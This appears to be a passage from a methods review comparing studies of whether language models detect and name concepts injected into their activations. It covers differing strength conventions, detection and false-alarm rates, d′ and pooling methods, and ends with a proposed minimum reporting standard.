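Lindsey's figure of about 20% comes with the condition "at the best layer and strength". Three later papers repeat the number without the condition. Fonseca Rivera gives about 20% for the best model. Thompson and colleagues give a 20% identification rate with no false positives. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues write that the most capable Claude models detected and named about 20% of injected concepts, which also changes the figure from a share of trials to a share of concepts. VentureBeat kept a version of the condition.

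Other papers describe the result without a number, and their descriptions vary. Rivera and Africa mention low reliability, while Hahami and colleagues say that large Claude models can "often" detect and identify an injected concept. Lindsey wrote that failures remain the norm.

Leaving out the condition matters most when the new paper's own figure is an average, or comes from a setting chosen on separate concepts. Picking the highest-scoring setting could have inflated the 20% that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues cite, but not the 33% they got on their held-back concepts.

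### Four studies of the same model

Differences between models can't explain why results for a single model disagree. Four teams have measured how often the untrained, instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B detects an injection:

| Study | Strength, as printed | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macar and colleagues | 4 | 38.2% | 0% | +38.2 |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 0.2 | 44.7% | 0.3% | +44.4 |
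| Singh and colleagues | 2.5 | 10.9% | 0% | +10.9 |
| Thompson and colleagues | 1 | 37.2% | 75.4% | −38.2 |

The first and last rows have almost the same detection rate but opposite net scores. A reader who saw only the raw rates would think that Thompson and colleagues had replicated Macar and colleagues' finding.

Differences in the prompts probably explain much of this. Macar and colleagues used Lindsey's wording, to which Gemma answers "no" by default. Thompson and colleagues used a mixture of wordings and code words, and had to add an instruction to answer from introspection because the untrained model often ignored the required format. They also injected at a lower strength and a later layer.

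Detection rates depend on the rest of the input as well as on the prompt and the injection. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues got their 44.7% with a plain gray image. When the image showed an unrelated object, detection at the same layer and strength fell to 15.3%, and the share of trials on which Gemma also named the concept correctly fell from 34.7% to 2.7%.

### Why strength 2 in one model is not strength 2 in another

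The strengths in the last table aren't on a common scale. Write *v* for the concept vector, *h* for the activation it is added to, and |*v*| and |*h*| for their lengths. Researchers use the strength α in at least three ways:

| What α multiplies | Length added | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| The vector as extracted | α × \|*v*\| | Lindsey, Rivera and Africa, Thompson and colleagues |
| The vector rescaled to length 1 | α | Hahami and colleagues |
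| The rescaled vector times the activation's length | α × \|*h*\| | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Zou and colleagues |

If the vector has length 100 and the activation has length 1,000, a strength of 2 adds a length of 200 when it multiplies the original vector, 2 when the vector is first scaled to length 1, and 2,000 when the vector is first scaled to the activation's length.

Strengths may not be comparable even between studies that use the same convention. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that concept vectors in Gemma3-27B are about 20 times as long at layer 41 as at layer 21, so under the first convention the same strength adds a proportionally longer vector at the later layer. The lengths of vectors and activations also differ between models. The ratio of the added vector's length to |*h*| is easier to compare.

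Even when strength is measured relative to the activation's length, equal values don't guarantee equal disturbance. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured it this way when they chose the best strength for each of six models, and the value was 0.2 for Gemma and 1.3 for another model. Some directions also affect a model more than others. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, argues that a random direction usually does less damage than a meaningful one of the same length, because it barely overlaps with the directions the model uses.

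Ferrara instead matches injections by how much they change the model's next-token probabilities. This is harder than matching their lengths. Ferrara matched a random direction's effect to that of the main intervention within about 1% in one model, but overshot by about 40% in another.

The number of affected tokens also matters. Rivera and Africa inject at one token, Thompson and colleagues throughout the prompt, and Lindsey throughout the answer, so the total disturbance would be very different even if each added vector had the same length.

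### The main studies side by side

The tables below use the current versions of the papers and show one result from each. "Unclear" means that the published description doesn't give enough information to determine the number.

| Study and model | Trained for the task | What counts as success | Success on injection trials | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | No | Detects and names | 20% of 50 | 0 of 100 |
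| Macar and colleagues, Gemma3-27B | No | Detects | 38.2% of 50,000 | 0%, count unclear |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | No | Detects, among coherent answers | 53.9% of at most 4,105 | 0 of 30 |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Gemma3-27B | No | Detects and names, and doesn't report seeing it | 34.7% of 150 | 3 of 972 |
| Singh and colleagues, Gemma3-27B | No | Chooses "injection" over "nothing" | 10.9% of 8,000 | 0%, count unclear |
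| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen-32B | No | Probability of "yes" | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Zou and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B | No | Picks the right place out of ten | 66.0%, count unclear | 12.2%, apparently of 180 |
| Rivera and Africa, Qwen 2.5 32B | Yes | Detects | 95.5%, count unclear | 0 of 125 |
| Thompson and colleagues, Gemma3-27B | Yes | Names | 84.6%, count unclear | 0%, count unclear |
| Hahami and colleagues, Llama 1B | Yes | Picks the right sentence out of ten | 60.6%, count unclear | No control trials |
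| Ferrara, Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | Detects an alteration | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

| Study | Concepts tested | How the setting was chosen | Controls besides plain trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | 50 | Best layer and strength, same trials | Random vectors, unrelated questions |
| Macar and colleagues | 500 | Best detect-and-name rate, same concepts | Varied prompts |
| Lederman and Mahowald | 821 | Best layer, averaged over five strengths | Unrelated questions, similar questions, another model |
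| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 150 | Best on 50 of the 150 | Random vectors, unrelated questions, pictures |
| Singh and colleagues | 32 | Best layer and strength, then new trials | Text that pushes a concept |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 9 | One of 24 prompts | Filler and off-topic documents |
| Zou and colleagues | 100 | Best on separate texts | Random vectors, concept words in the text |
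| Rivera and Africa | 121 | Layer fixed in advance, strength unclear | Random vectors, misleading prompts |
| Thompson and colleagues | 50 | Layer taken from earlier work, strength 1 | Unrelated questions |
| Hahami and colleagues | Up to 1,000 | Average over all settings | Unrelated questions, in an untrained model |
| Ferrara | None (100 random directions) | Layer fixed in advance | None for the trained model |

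No two rows are similar enough to compare their success rates directly, and some of the differences are hard to see from the headline figures. For example, Zou and colleagues chose their 100 test concepts from the 300 that their models had located most accurately in a preliminary test. Their false-alarm rates also depend on how they labelled the ten places. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly chose a place on 87% of the trials without an injection.

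None of the later studies in the tables tests a Claude model, so none directly checks the 20% figure. Comparisons within a single study, such as Qwen 2.5 32B before and after training, are the most reliable because the prompt, concepts and grading stay the same.

### Which scores can be compared

Net scores from two studies are comparable only if both studies define hits and false alarms the same way and their prompts leave the models about equally prone to say "yes". When control trials produce no false alarms, the net score, unlike d′, stays stable as more of these trials are added.

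d′ is the better choice when two models differ in their readiness to say "yes", as long as both make some errors. Ferrara's trained model detected all 100 alterations with no false alarms in 100 control trials, and the paper reports a d′ of 5.15. That is the highest value the test could produce, because Ferrara replaces rates of 0 and 1 with 0.5% and 99.5%. With 50 trials of each kind, the same perfect performance would give 4.65, and with 1,000 it would give 6.58 (both calculated here).

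Small samples also make low d′ values unreliable. In Ferrara's tests of eight untrained models, Mistral-7B had a d′ of 0.54 after 68 pairs of trials and 0.37 after 74. In a separate batch of 3,646 pairs, its d′ was 0.02. Ferrara estimates that the 95% interval for d′ is about 1.2 units wide with 32 test items per condition and still almost half a unit wide with 256.

The area under the ROC curve avoids the problem of thresholds but depends on which of the model's outputs the researcher scores. In Ferrara's study, untrained Qwen2.5-7B answered on practically every trial that nothing had changed, so its yes-or-no answers give an area of 0.500, which is chance. But it stated lower confidence in that answer on trials with an alteration, and the area for its confidence is 0.647. Studies that scored only the answers or only the confidence would reach opposite conclusions about the same trials.

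Forced-choice accuracy means little without the number of options. The usual correction for guessing helps, but it doesn't make tests with different numbers of options fully comparable. If the evidence is graded and follows normal curves, one fixed ability gives these worked values:

| Number of options | Accuracy when d′ is 2 | After correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 84% |
| 5 | 79% | 73% |
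| 10 | 67% | 64% |

A model that gets 79% with five sentences may therefore be no worse than one that gets 92% with two.

Mutual information has a similar limitation, because its maximum rises with the number of concepts. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues divide the 1.05 bits they measured by the maximum for nine concepts, which gives 33.1%. The same 1.05 bits would be 19% of the maximum for 50 concepts (calculated here). Dividing by the maximum puts both tests on a 0% to 100% scale, but nine hand-picked concepts are easier to tell apart than 50, so equal percentages don't imply equal ability.

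The detection rate and false-alarm rate are easier to compare between studies than any of these scores when both rates come from the same prompt and are reported with their counts.

### Pooling studies

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they combine studies of a diagnostic test. Each study has a hit rate among ill patients and a false-alarm rate among healthy ones, and clinics that use a looser threshold have more of both. Averaging the two rates separately ignores this link. In 2005, Reitsma and colleagues proposed a model that keeps each pair together, which is now a standard method. For study *i*, with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, it assumes that

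(logit Hᵢ, logit Fᵢ) follows a two-dimensional normal distribution, where logit *p* = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

The model estimates five numbers: the average of each logit, how much each varies between studies, and the correlation between them. It allows for chance variation in each study's counts, so a false-alarm rate of 0 in 30 trials gets much less weight than 0 in 1,000. It produces an average pair of rates with a region of uncertainty around it, or a curve showing how hits and false alarms rise together.

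Adding up the raw counts from all the studies is simpler but can understate ability. Suppose two models both have a d′ of 2. One is cautious, with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms, and the other says "yes" readily, with 97.7% hits and 50% false alarms. With equal numbers of trials, the combined rates are 73.9% hits and 26.1% false alarms, which give a d′ of only 1.3.

Combining two models with opposite response biases seems to have lowered d′ in Ferrara's data, although the effects there are tiny. The d′ is 0.017 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.022 for Mistral-7B, but 0.0039 for the two combined. Qwen nearly always answered "no". The published figures fit almost exactly if Mistral nearly always answered "yes", but this is an inference, not a result from the paper.

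The medical model would account for the difference in thresholds, but applying it to the studies in the tables would still be misleading. It assumes that the studies all measure roughly the same thing, but some count detections while others count correct names or correct places. Several report results from their best setting, and averaging those would give too high an estimate. An average across trained and untrained models would describe neither group. Three of the untrained results also come from the same Gemma model, so they are not independent samples of what language models can do. The medical model also has five numbers to estimate, which is a lot for so few studies, especially when most of the false-alarm counts are zero.

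Pooling figures would make sense for repeated tests of one model with the same prompt, vectors and definition of success. Several labs could each run a few hundred trials with different words, and the variation between labs would show how well the result replicates.

### A minimum report

Much of the difficulty comes from missing information, not from the choice of score. A paper on concept injection should give at least:

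- **The four counts** of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections at the chosen setting, with correct names and incoherent answers counted separately.
- **Results for each concept**, including the wrong names the model gave.
- **The full grid** of layers, strengths and prompts, with the number of trials at each setting and the rule for choosing among them.
- **Every control**, with its counts, at the same setting as the main result.
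- **Intervals** that allow for differences between concepts, and an upper limit wherever there were no false alarms.
- **The lengths** of the vectors and activations, and which tokens the injection affected.

A file with one line per trial would supply nearly all the information needed to compare figures across studies. Each line needs the concept, layer, strength, prompt, type of trial, full answer and grade. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), which tested whether models report injected pain states, comes with every raw result. It found that models reported these states no more often than on matched controls, except in one case where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. Other researchers can use the released data to rescore that case by their own criteria.
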